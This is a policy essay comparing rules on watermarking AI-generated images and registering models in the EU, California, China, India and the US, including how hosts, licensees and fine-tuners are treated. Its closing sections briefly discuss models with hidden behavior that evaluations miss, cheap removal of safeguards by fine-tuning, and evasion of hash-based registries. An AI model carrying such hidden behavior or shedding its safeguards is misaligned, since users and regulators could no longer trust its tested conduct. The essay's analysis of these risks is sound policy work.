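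The relief does not cover marking. A three-person firm still needs both layers of marking for its pictures and a detector for as long as it operates. If it replaces the detector, the new one must recognize old marks, and if it closes, it must give its detector to the authorities. Existing tools make this manageable for pictures. A firm selling a text generator has a harder job because it needs a watermark that works on its particular model and a way to vet the experts who ask for access.

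### The measure for open weights that disappeared

*First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, December 17, 2025) would have required much more of people who publish models than the final Code does. Under Measure 1.3, signatories releasing open-weight models "will implement structural marking techniques encoded in the weights". The table compares that draft with the final text. "Must" applies only to signatories.

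| Subject | First draft, December 2025 | Final Code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Publishers must encode a mark in the weights during training | No separate measure |
| All generative models | Makers must build in marking and supply a detector before release | Encouraged to do both |
| AI detectors that need no mark | Makers of models for use in other companies' systems must build them | Optional, and not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements |
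| Removing marks | Terms or documentation must prohibit it | Open-source releases need only alert users to good practice |
| Marking tools made by others | Usable only if the maker takes responsibility for compliance | Usable, with the signatory responsible |

By March, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, had dropped the open-weight measure and made marking by model makers voluntary. They explained that they had made elements voluntary where these went beyond the Act's obligations. They did not name Measure 1.3, but the explanation fits it, because Article 50(2) binds providers of systems, and someone who publishes only weights is not a system provider.

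That March draft would still have let companies rely on marking tools only from organizations that had signed the Code's section for providers. A small firm could not have relied on the watermark in an open model whose developer had not signed, or on a free library maintained by volunteers. The final text has no such condition, which may help small firms more than the permission to charge heavy users.

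The case for the original measure was reasonable. Marks built into a few widely used models would reach many image services at once, and people running an unmodified copy at home would produce marked files automatically.

The case against it was stronger, at least for text, because further training on ordinary text erases most marks built into a model's weights. Even the first draft's glossary described the security of such marks as "inherently limited", because the watermarking key in effect comes with the model.

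The Code is also voluntary, so a lab that did not want to mark its weights could have declined to sign. Article 50(2) does not bind publishers of weights, so nobody could have asked the lab to prove that it had another method. The measure would mostly have bound labs that were willing to mark their weights anyway.

Because it was dropped, a lab can publish an unmarked model, a hobbyist can adapt it and a neighbor can run it at home for private use without any of them breaking Article 50. Article 50 also does not prohibit a private user from removing a mark from the model, though signatories promise not to supply tools meant to get around marks.

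### Who signed

Roughly 190 organizations had signed the Code by the end of July, and about half were small and recent companies, according to the European Commission (2026). Fewer organizations committed to marking than that total suggests. The Commission's list, which it keeps updating, shows 95 signatories for the section on marking and 192 for the section on labels for deployers. Some organizations signed both.

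The 95 include at least eight companies that have published open-weight models: Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Black Forest Labs matters most for images because many image services build on its models. Not all 95 are model developers, since the list also includes sellers of marking tools, an airline and the provincial council of Barcelona.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Stability AI and Hugging Face are not among the 95. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish some of the most widely used open models, and Stability AI made three of the five open models whose output Rijsbosch and colleagues found unmarked. No promise under the Code covers these models, so a firm that builds on one has to check for itself whether the output carries a mark. The four companies may still mark the output of their own services.

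### Suspicion of those who don't sign

The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states are represented, judged the Code adequate in July. Signatories in any member state can cite the Code to show that they comply, while non-signatories have to convince the authorities by other means.

The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) says that staying out of the Code does not breach the Act, but that non-signatories should be able to document how their measures meet Article 50. They may have to compare those measures with the Code's point by point and may get more requests for information and access. Different national authorities will assess their methods individually. Reed Smith adds that authorities may treat adherence to the Code as a reason to reduce a fine.

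This resembles default suspicion in that the authorities look harder at a provider because it lacks a signature, before they have any evidence that its marks fail. A signature is also weak evidence of good conduct, because a company can sign before it has shown that its marks work. The Commission says that adherence is not conclusive proof of compliance.

A company that hasn't signed the Code can keep selling its product while it answers the authorities' questions, and it pays a fine only if it breaks Article 50. Signatories must also test their marks and show the authorities their documentation on request. But a company that uses the Code's two layers can cite the Code to explain its choice, while a company with its own method has to justify that method itself. This is closer to a heavier burden of explanation than to a presumption of guilt. The suspicion also doesn't extend to the content,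 since no viewer or platform has to treat a non-signatory's pictures differently.

The burden will be heaviest for small providers with unusual products. A large company can pay lawyers to compare its system with the Code, but a volunteer project that distributes a complete image program may have nobody to do so. The Code also does not let a project sign only the parts it can manage, so one that could add metadata and a watermark but not maintain a detector must either accept the whole provider section or not sign it.

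Since the transition period ended on December 2, the authorities can apply Article 50(2) to older generators as well as new ones. It is hard to predict from the texts how strict they will be. Garina notes that there are no common benchmarks yet and that much depends on how authorities judge compliance in practice. Faegre Drinker finds this difficulty clearest for generated text, where the duty already applies but robust marking methods are still scarce.

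## Model hosts that must refuse unmarked models: California

California requires anyone who produces a generative AI system available to the public in the state to mark its output, whereas the EU's Article 50 places no marking duty on someone who publishes only weights. From January 1, 2027, California will also forbid model hosts to knowingly offer systems that don't mark their output. Legislators took four bills and three years to reach these rules. AB 3211, the one that failed, would have gone furthest in casting doubt on unmarked content.

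### A label for unknown origin

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote AB 3211 in 2024. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 3211 (Digital Content Provenance Standards)* (2024), a platform with at least two million monthly users in California would have had to check every upload for provenance data. If it found none, or could not read what it found, it would have had to label the content as having "unknown provenance" and add the phrase "unknown creation process" to the file's provenance data, so that the warning could stay with the file on other sites.

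AB 3211 would have required platforms to label any picture that lacked a mark, whereas a platform in China needs some trace of AI before it warns viewers. The bystander's photograph and the invented protest picture would have received the same label. In the earlier feed of 4,000 genuine pictures and 1,000 generated ones, 38 percent of the generated ones were marked. Even if the platform read every mark, it would have labeled 4,620 of the 5,000 pictures, and only 13 percent of those would have been synthetic. Each label would have been accurate, since nobody had recorded where the pictures came from, but viewers would have learned almost nothing about any one picture from a label that appeared on nine in ten.

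An earlier draft of the bill also barred hosts from offering any generative system that did not place "maximally indelible" watermarks. In *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*, the policy analyst Dean Ball criticized this rule, which he thought could force Hugging Face to take down most of its generative models. That draft also told developers to keep a public database of fingerprints of potentially deceptive output, which a developer of open weights cannot do without seeing what users generate. The version in AGORA did not require a database, and it let a host offer any system that allowed marking "to the greatest extent possible". But a host could break the rule without knowing it, and the penalty was up to $25,000 for an unintentional violation and up to $100,000 for an intentional one.

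AB 3211 passed the Assembly unanimously but never became law. Wicks returned the next year with AB 853, which dropped the "unknown provenance" label. According to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), from January 1, 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect provenance data that follows an established standard, let users inspect it, and not knowingly strip it. Their interface must also show "whether provenance data is available". The more natural reading is that this requirement concerns files whose data reliably shows an AI or camera origin, so a file with nothing attached needs no notice, though a very cautious platform might read it as calling for a note on every unmarked file.

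### Three laws in one chapter

The law now in force began as SB 942, the *California AI Transparency Act*, which Senator Josh Becker wrote in 2024 and the legislature later amended twice. The original act was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but AB 853 postponed it to August 2.

| Law | Developers covered | Rule for hosts | If a licensee disables the marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 942 (2024) | Those with over a million monthly visitors or users | None | Developer revokes the license within 96 hours |
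| AB 853 (2025) | Same | From 2027, may not knowingly offer systems that don't place disclosures | Same |
| SB 1000 (2026) | All whose systems are publicly accessible in the state | Same | Developer terminates the license or sends a notice within 72 hours |

Governor Newsom signed SB 1000 on September 30, 2026, after the Assembly passed it 72 to 0, and it took effect that day. The million-user threshold had been in force for less than two months.

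SB 1000 did not change the sentence about hosts. But that sentence refers to the disclosures that Section 22757.3 requires of "covered providers", and SB 1000 changed who counts as one. Hosts had been preparing for a rule about a small number of very popular systems, and the rule now covers any publicly accessible generator of images, video or audio.

### What a developer owes

The enacted text, as published by CalMatters, defines a covered provider as a person who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, regardless of revenue, staff or number of users. According to the Senate's analysis, lawmakers removed an earlier threshold so that the duties would also apply to people who download and modify open-source systems.

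The Act has no exemption for open models, students or small firms. It excludes products that provide only video games without user-made content and, until 2029, systems designed mainly as assistive technology, such as a synthetic voice for someone who cannot speak. A developer who falsely claims the assistive-technology exemption owes $50,000 for each day the claim stands.

Legislators knew how to exempt open software, because they did so when they revised a requirement that operating systems ask for users' ages (Slater 2026, *Supporting Openness & Safety*). The revised bill excludes anyone who distributes an operating system under a license that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it.

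The Act also lacks the EU's distinction between a model and a complete system. It defines a hosting platform to include sites that offer a system's "source code or model weights" for download, which suggests that publishing weights is enough to make a system publicly accessible. Style add-ons are harder to classify because they generate nothing until combined with a model.

A covered provider has three main duties:

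1. Put a latent disclosure, meaning a hidden machine-readable one, in every image, video or audio file that the system creates or substantially alters. It must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content.
2. Offer the public a free tool that checks files for those disclosures.
3. Tell anyone who receives a license to the system what the Act requires of them.

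Generated text needs no disclosure, and the provider no longer has to offer a visible label. In support of dropping the label requirement, the company ForensicVB told legislators of reports that offenders were labeling real child abuse images as AI-generated to divert investigators.

The marking duty applies "to the extent it is technically feasible". That condition now covers the whole list, whereas earlier versions attached it to particular items. Under the old law, it also mattered whether conveying the information was "reasonable". SB 1000 deleted that word, so developers can no longer argue that marking is unreasonable because it is expensive.

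The requirement that the disclosure be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" applies to the mark in a finished picture, not to the marking step in a downloaded model. But the Act also requires the disclosure to record when the picture was made. A watermark trained into a model can't do this because it is the same in every picture, but a program published with the weights can. Read literally, the Act therefore requires more of a developer who publishes a complete program than of one who publishes only weights. It doesn't specify whether the latter must also write such a program to make full marking feasible.

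The verification tool requirement has no feasibility clause. A small developer can rely on someone else's tool, which is SB 1000's most useful concession to people without their own servers. The tool must be able to read the developer's disclosures, and users must be able to reach it through the system's own interface. Bare weights have no interface, so a student who links to a public verifier from the model's download page can't be sure that this complies.

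### A student's upload

Suppose a student in California downloads an open image model, trains it further on 1970s travel posters, and uploads the new weights to a model host on January 1, 2027, without adding any marking.

| Who | Duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Lab that published the original model | Mark its own model's output, offer a tool, inform licensees, and act if it knows the student disabled the marking | $5,000 for each day of violation |
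| Student | Mark output, offer a tool, inform people who license the new model | $5,000 for each day of violation |
| Model host | Not knowingly offer the model | $5,000 per violation, with no daily count |
| Person who runs the model at home | None, unless they modify it and receive a notice | Probably $5,000 per violation |
| Social network with over two million users | Preserve and display provenance data | $5,000 for each day of violation |

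If the weights stay online until the end of May, the student will have violated the Act for 151 days and could owe $755,000, plus the state's legal costs. The amount per violation is fixed, and the Act has no lower rate for individuals. Under the EU's rules, a small company's fine depends on its turnover. California counts violations by the day, so a thousand unmarked pictures don't increase the total. A prosecutor could perhaps argue that a missing disclosure and a missing tool are two violations each day.

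The host risks a much smaller penalty for the same model. The clause that makes each day a separate violation lists covered providers, large platforms and makers of recording devices, but not hosts. If one model counts as one violation, a host that knowingly kept the student's weights online for all 151 days would owe $5,000. Its risk comes from hosting many such models, since a thousand would cost it $5 million.

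Only the attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue. The Assembly's appropriations committee expected "potential minor costs" for enforcement, which doesn't suggest many lawsuits against students. However, that estimate may not reassure someone deciding whether to upload a hobby project.

The student could comply by publishing a short program with the weights. The program would write a C2PA record with the required details and add a watermark from a free library, because the record alone is easy to remove. If the original model has a watermark in its decoder and the student trains only other parts, that watermark will survive, but it would identify the lab. The Act requires the name of the student, who is the covered provider of the new version. People who publish models under a pseudonym would have to find out whether a pseudonym satisfies the Act.

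### What a host has to know

The Act doesn't define "knowingly". A host that has never examined the student's model presumably doesn't know whether the model marks its output. A host that receives an email from a researcher with a dozen unmarked test pictures does know, at least once someone there has read it. Some hosts fall between these cases because they have general reasons for suspicion. Rijsbosch and colleagues reported that five popular models produced unmarked pictures through Hugging Face's image tool, and a prosecutor could ask whether anyone at the company had read the study.

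The clause that frees developers from monitoring their licensees doesn't cover hosts. The law also gives hosts no procedure for handling complaints, no deadline for removing a model after a report, and no protection if they remove one by mistake. The ban has no exception for older models, so it applies equally to an abandoned image generator from 2023 and one published next month. It shouldn't apply to text-only models, because Section 22757.3 requires no disclosures from them.

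Dean Ball is more critical in *Turning a Blind Eye*, a Hyperdimensional essay on the laws that Newsom signed in 2025. He writes that AB 853 deputizes hosts to enforce the Transparency Act. This is fair, because once a host knows of a violation, it must act against its own user without waiting for a court or regulator to rule on the model. Ball also writes that Hugging Face must now ensure every uploaded model complies, but this goes beyond the text, since a host that doesn't know about a violation hasn't committed one.

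A host could wait for complaints and remove models as they are reported. This costs least and keeps most models online, but a rival or a campaigner could report thousands of models at once, and the Act gives uploaders no right of reply.

A more thorough option is to test uploads by running each image model on a few prompts and searching the images for marks. Metadata is easy to find, but a watermark can be found only with its matching detector, so the test would fail some models that do mark their images. It would also fail weights that rely on a separate program to add the mark, unless the host ran that program too.

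Most hosts would probably find it easier to ask uploaders whether a model places the required disclosures, which would also give the host a record to show a prosecutor. If an uploader answers "no", the host knows the model doesn't comply and must refuse it. A blank answer doesn't give the host that knowledge, and the statute leaves the state to prove what the host knew, but a careful lawyer might still advise refusing the model. The host's terms of service would then bar any model without a declaration until its developer supplied one, creating a default suspicion that the statute doesn't require.

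Because the ban concerns downloads by California residents, a host could also hide undeclared models only from visitors with Californian internet addresses. Researchers and companies in the state would lose access to those models, though anyone with a VPN could get around the block.

### Licenses that nobody can revoke

The loudest argument over SB 1000 was about licenses. The June draft required developers to make continued compliance a term of their licenses and reserve the right to terminate. A developer that learned an identifiable licensee had modified the system so that it no longer complied had to end that licensee's authorization within 72 hours.

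GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs objected to license revocation in a joint letter. Open-source licenses are meant to be perpetual and irrevocable, so that people can build on a project without fearing that its owner will withdraw permission. The companies considered revocation unnecessary because anyone who modifies and deploys a system must comply themselves. They asked California to copy the EU's code of practice, under which open-source developers need only tell users about good practice in their documentation.

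The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software, answered them in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (Kühn, 2026). Kühn argues that the conflict is hypothetical because the systems the public uses aren't open source. Kühn also argues that permissive licenses such as MIT, though irrevocable, let a redistributor add terms, including one about disclosures, and that the GPL, a license that requires modified versions to stay open, already ends for anyone who breaks its conditions.

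The argument that the conflict is hypothetical holds for ChatGPT but not for a small image model released under the MIT license, and the June draft already covered such models. The argument about added terms is legally correct, but a license with added terms would no longer be the one developers rely on, and the new terms couldn't apply to copies already released without them. Kühn explains that under the GPL, if a legal duty contradicts the license, everyone in the chain must stop distributing the software. The statute and the license are then compatible only because distribution ends, which is close to what the companies feared.

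WITNESS (2026) found Kühn persuasive and wrote to Becker on August 17 to defend the draft. It argued that a developer's own compliance protects nobody after a licensee removes the marking, and that only termination can then stop the licensee. If only some AI content is marked, people will learn that marks are unreliable.

Four days later the legislature amended the bill. The contract terms were gone, and a developer could choose between terminating the license and sending a notice. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) sets out the process that became law:

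1. The developer informs licensees of their obligations when it grants the license.
2. If it knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to terminate or give notice.
3. A licensee who gets a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using and sharing it, and to report which they did.
4. If no report comes, or the licensee admits to having done neither, the developer tells the attorney general.

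Under this version, a developer never has to revoke an open license. The licensee keeps the copyright holder's permission, but state law forbids them to keep using the modified system. The companies kept their licenses intact but didn't get the light rule they had asked for, since a notice in the documentation doesn't satisfy the 72-hour duty. WITNESS lost compulsory termination, but licensees who remove marking still face a consequence.

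The process will seldom reach anyone who downloads a model anonymously, because developers need not monitor or investigate licensees and their duty begins only when they know of an identifiable person. It suits a lab with a few dozen commercial customers much better than one with a million unknown licensees.

### Becker's case and what the final text settled

Becker argues for covering everyone because adding today's provenance standards costs little compared with developing a model. That is hard to dispute for a company that trains an image model from scratch. But the student's fine-tune may have taken a few dollars and an evening, so the marking program, the verifier and the legal reading would be most of the work.

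The argument for common formats is stronger. SB 1000 requires disclosures to work with widely recognized industry standards because large platforms only have to read data in those formats. Without this requirement, a developer could mark every file in a private format, and no platform would show the disclosure to viewers. Indicator's audits found much the same failure between Meta, Google and LinkedIn.

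In *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), published by his office, Senator Josh Becker says the law aims to give people better information, not to tell them what to believe. The chairs of the group that drafted the EU code's marking rules add that California's law helped them define those rules. A developer who follows the EU code's two layers, signed metadata and a watermark, will have done much of what California requires.

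Critics and supporters of the bill had asked for other changes. Ball had pointed out in 2025 that nobody had defined a "user" of an open-weight model, so developers couldn't tell whether they had passed the million-user threshold. WITNESS wanted systems that crop or convert a marked file to attach a new disclosure linked to the old one, since even a small edit breaks a C2PA record's match with the file. WITNESS found in its review of records on major platforms that such breaks were among the most common ways provenance disappeared. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy wanted to keep visible labels as an option for users.

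| Objection or request | Result in the enacted law |
|---|---|
| Developers can't revoke open licenses (GitHub and its allies) | Met, since a notice is enough |
| Duties should follow what an actor knows and controls (Slater) | Mostly met for licensees and hosts, less so for the verification tool |
| "User" has no clear meaning for open weights (Ball) | Settled by covering everyone |
| Hosts become enforcers (Ball) | Not met |
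| Edited files should get a new, linked disclosure (WITNESS) | Not adopted |
| Visible labels should remain an option (California Initiative for Technology & Democracy) | Not adopted |

Removing the threshold answered Ball's complaint about uncertainty in the way that open-source developers probably wanted least.

### Courts and Washington

Legal proceedings have blocked two of the three election deepfake laws that California passed in 2024, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis. One required large platforms to remove or label certain content before elections, and the other prohibited distributing some deceptively altered election material. The Transparency Act is less vulnerable to legal challenge because it requires developers to attach facts about origin and doesn't forbid anyone to publish a picture. Its ban on hosting may be the most vulnerable part, since it keeps software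 from people who could use it lawfully.

Federal policy is moving away from such laws. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that executives of the top AI companies met President Trump in late September to endorse industry self-regulation, while Newsom was deciding which bills to sign. Their endorsement doesn't displace a state statute; that would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

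## Models that must be registered before they are trusted

In California, a model can go online and be refused later, once its host knows that the output lacks marks. Under a registry, the developer applies to an authority before launch, and the public may not use the service until the authority has listed it. China has used this system for public generative AI since 2023.

### Getting on China's list

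Article 17 of the Interim Measures, China's 2023 rules for generative AI, requires operators of services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 ChinaTalk study by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers and finds that the requirement generally applies to every chatbot or image generator open to the public.

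The Measures borrow an older procedure, the algorithm filing that China introduced in 2022 for recommendation systems. Companies could complete it up to ten working days after launch, and it was largely a formality. For generative services, regulators then added a much harder model filing without first writing detailed rules for it. Guangzhou's municipal guide to model filing describes the steps:

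1. The company gets a form from the provincial cyberspace office and assesses its own model.
2. It submits the assessment with its user agreement, data annotation rules, blocked keywords and test questions.
3. It gives officials test accounts, some with its extra content filters on and some with them off.
4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes it and applies again.
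5. The CAC in Beijing repeats the review and issues a filing number.

The accounts without filters are useful because the national safety standard applies to what the model itself writes, before any filter removes it. The standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025, and supports the filing process. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, harm to the national image, discrimination and invasion of privacy. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must contain none of them. The questions target those risks, so a 90 percent pass rate doesn't mean that one in ten ordinary answers is unlawful.

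The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass by training the model to avoid every sensitive subject. Generated images and videos must also carry the labels that other Chinese rules require. A filing number is therefore some evidence that a service labels its output, but most of the testing concerns the content of the model's answers.

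Products that only call a filed model through a programming interface go through a lighter procedure called registration. The provincial office handles it, and the company doesn't have to submit a security assessment report. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026), a consultancy's advice to foreign companies, gives a timeline of several weeks to several months even for this route.

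The lists have grown quickly. The figures below come from Cui (2025) for the first two years, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) for the third, and Sabio for 2026.

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |

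Scholars disagree about whether this is a registry or a license. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many firms merely register their assessments, and Matt Sheehan, who wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. For public chatbots, the lawyers' accounts support Sheehan. The lawyers described repeated rounds of testing and further training, during which officials could keep a model offline.

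### Services that are not on the list

A live service must prominently display its model's name and its filing or registration number, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Users can look for the number, but app stores do most of the checking. On July 31, 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services without Chinese permits, according to the law firm Han Kun (2023). Huawei's app store now has a special review of filings and labels for generative AI apps.

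Regulators also search for unlisted services. These were one of six targets of a 2025 campaign in Shanghai that took down about 2,700 AI agents, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, warns that the CAC may take an unfiled service offline, especially if it has many users or generates illegal content. A national campaign that began in April 2026 had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents by early July, Xinhua reported. That total also includes cases of weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels, so it doesn't show how many products were targeted only for being unlisted.

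A missing entry is also ambiguous because the CAC publishes only successful registrations. An unlisted model may have failed, still be in testing, or never have needed to file. Bit Wise cites a May 2024 estimate that China had 305 large models, about 45 percent of them registered. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305, and some of those were probably never meant for the public. An unlisted public chatbot has almost certainly skipped a legal requirement, but an unlisted model in a research paper has not, and its absence from the list has no bearing on its quality.

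### Weights without a service

China's treatment of open-weight models depends on whether they are offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 of the Interim Measures, published by the Cyberspace Administration of China, excludes companies, universities and others who develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. Sabio's guide helps clarify the cases in between.

| What someone does in mainland China | Likely requirement |
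|---|---|
| Runs a downloaded model at home | None |
| Uses it only for research or for its own staff | None |
| Publishes weights and offers no service | None under the Interim Measures |
| Builds a public app that calls a filed model | Registration |
| Runs an open model on its own servers for the public | Full filing |
| Fine-tunes or merges models and offers the result to the public | Full filing |

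The third row needs a caveat, because the 2022 deep synthesis rules also require suppliers of the underlying technology to file their algorithms. A lab that supplies its model to other companies' services may have to file even if it has no chatbot of its own.

The fifth row affects the many organizations that adopted DeepSeek's open models in early 2025. Li and Xu's law firm note, *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, mentions government service portals in Guangdong and Jiangsu that connected to them. A portal that calls DeepSeek's own filed service can probably register. One that runs its own copy for the public probably has to file, even if the weights are identical.

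Companies must also file models that run on phones if they offer them as a service. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* lists Apple Intelligence among the filed services, and the law firm Merits & Tree (2026) notes that seven more phone-based services completed filing in July. Under the safety standard, users should activate such a model through an official channel, and the phone should screen the model's output against keyword lists, keep safety logs and receive security updates. A weights file on a model host cannot provide these controls.

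### India's two weeks

On March 1, 2024, India's IT ministry advised platforms to get "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. The permission rule had no list, test or settled procedure. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) connects the advisory to the approaching national elections and to an answer Google's Gemini gave a journalist about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The advisory also asked for a pop-up warning users that the output might be wrong, and for metadata in AI-generated content so that officials could trace it.

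Platforms had 15 days to comply. According to Mondaq's *Navigating MeitY's Advisory on Deployment of AI Models*, applicants might have had to demonstrate their product or put it through a stress test. The ministry did not say how much testing was enough, and every language model makes mistakes, so a cautious company could have concluded that all of them were "unreliable". Start-ups objected. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India" (IPRMENTLAW, 2024).

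On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory. The new version dropped the permission requirement and the status report that platforms would have had to submit, according to Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout*. It kept the warnings about unreliable output. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, treats the reversal as evidence that the government can adapt quickly. The reversal also suggests that an approval requirement is more workable when applicants know where to apply and roughly what will be tested, as they do under China's slow and opaque filing process.

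### Setting a threshold

Scholars and lawmakers who want registries for the most powerful models usually set a numerical threshold instead of using words like "under-tested". In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of large models in the United States, so that the government would at least know what models existed and who was building them. Later that year President Biden ordered developers to report models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

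The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and the Commission publishes a list of these models. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, classifies systems by risk instead of computing power, and providers must notify the science ministry of medium- and high-risk systems before putting them into use.

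The EU's notification rule is less strict than China's filing requirement, because an EU developer must by law notify but does not have to wait for approval. The computing threshold also spares hobbyists and small firms, whose training runs are many thousands of times too small to reach it. But only the developer knows how much computing a training run used, so an outsider who finds an unlisted model can't easily tell whether it should be on the list.

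### When a copy becomes a new model

Any registry needs a way for inspectors to tell whether a model is the one that was registered. This is easy for an exact copy, because the inspector can hash the weights file and compare the result with the hash stored in the registry. But if somebody changes a single weight, even by an amount too small to affect any answer, the hashes will no longer match. Quantization and merging both change nearly every weight.

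A list of forbidden hashes is almost useless, since anyone can alter a model in a minute so that its hash no longer matches. A list of approved hashes is secure against such changes, but only because it treats everything else as suspect, including a compressed version of an approved model that somebody made to fit on a laptop. It can also miss changes made by a LoRA add-on, which often comes as a separate file. The original weights then still match their hash, while the combined model behaves quite differently.

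Regulators differ widely on which changes to a model trigger new obligations. In China, according to Sabio, anyone who fine-tunes a model, or uses LoRA to create a distinct one, and offers it to the public will probably need a new filing. A new interface or set of prompts doesn't create a new model. Connecting the model to a document database is a borderline case, which Sabio advises companies to settle with the local office. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models use a threshold based on computing power. As a rule of thumb, they treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 10^25 operations to train, that is about 3.3 × 10^24, far more than an ordinary fine-tune needs.

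Almost none of the edited models on Hugging Face would cross the European threshold. This spares their makers a burden, but a cheap fine-tune can remove a model's safeguards, and the original's place on a list is then falsely reassuring. Under the Chinese approach, each public derivative has to be examined again, which costs far more and is practical only because the duty is limited to public services.

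### Fingerprints

Model fingerprinting is meant to identify a model's descendants even after they have been modified. An inspector who has the files can compare the weights directly, since a fine-tuned copy usually stays much closer to its parent than to any unrelated model. An inspector who can only query an online service can compare its answers with those of known models. The developer can also prepare in advance by training the model to give an unusual reply to an unusual prompt, keeping both secret, and later checking whether a suspect service gives the same reply.

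All of these tests are statistical, so a registry that relied on them would wrongly accuse some people. Suppose a host receives 10,000 models, and 200 of them are undeclared descendants of a model it must refuse. A test that catches 90 percent of descendants and wrongly matches 1 percent of the others would flag 180 models correctly and 98 incorrectly, so about a third of its matches would be wrong. The host could use a match as a reason to question the uploader, but a rule that removed matched models automatically would be hard to defend.

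Further training can weaken planted replies. Comparing weights can't detect distillation, because the student may differ from its teacher in size and design and share none of its weights. Some people would still call the student a derivative.

### Suspicion by country of origin

In the United States, the strongest recent case for distrusting models as a class concerns their origin. On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a joint report under their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that its 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairs also want a standard for where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a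 list of the models inside a product. These proposals are not yet binding.

The report's main case studies are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where an assistant handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

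The chairs worry first about dependence. They compare the models with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later set up a $5 billion program to replace that equipment. The chairs expect models to be harder to remove, because people can adapt and rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. They also argue that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models, that state support keeps prices below what American rivals can match, and that a model may have hidden behavior that ordinary evaluations miss.

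A downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer does later, so Airbnb depends on China less than a carrier that needed Huawei's spare parts and updates. Access to newer versions is less certain. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) says Chinese regulators were reportedly discussing limits on overseas access to the most advanced models. If they impose them, a company that has built its products around Qwen could be stuck on an old release.

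The argument from copying is about fairness to American developers and gives customers little reason to think the resulting model is unsafe. The cybersecurity argument is serious but supports a different remedy. The chairs cite reports that the hackers who breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. They also say that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful open model by the Chinese company Zhipu for a few thousand dollars. Barring federal contractors from using these models wouldn't stop attackers from downloading them.

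The best reason to consider a model's origin is that it may have hidden behavior. If a developer could train a model to misbehave only in rare circumstances, testers might never see it happen, and a buyer would have to rely partly on who made the model. For the same reason, viewers give more credit to a picture from a trusted agency. The risk justifies more caution from a defense contractor than from a food delivery company. It also applies to an American model that an anonymous user has fine-tuned, which a rule based only on nationality would allow.

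A ban would have a drawback that the chairs acknowledge. In a letter to DoorDash, released with the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they recognized that companies may choose these models because they are capable, inexpensive and easy to customize. The joint report finds that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. China Daily's *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026), an opinion piece in a state-owned newspaper with an obvious interest in the argument, argues that open weights keep AI from belonging only to a few large corporations. A small American firm that can't afford a proprietary model might still agree.

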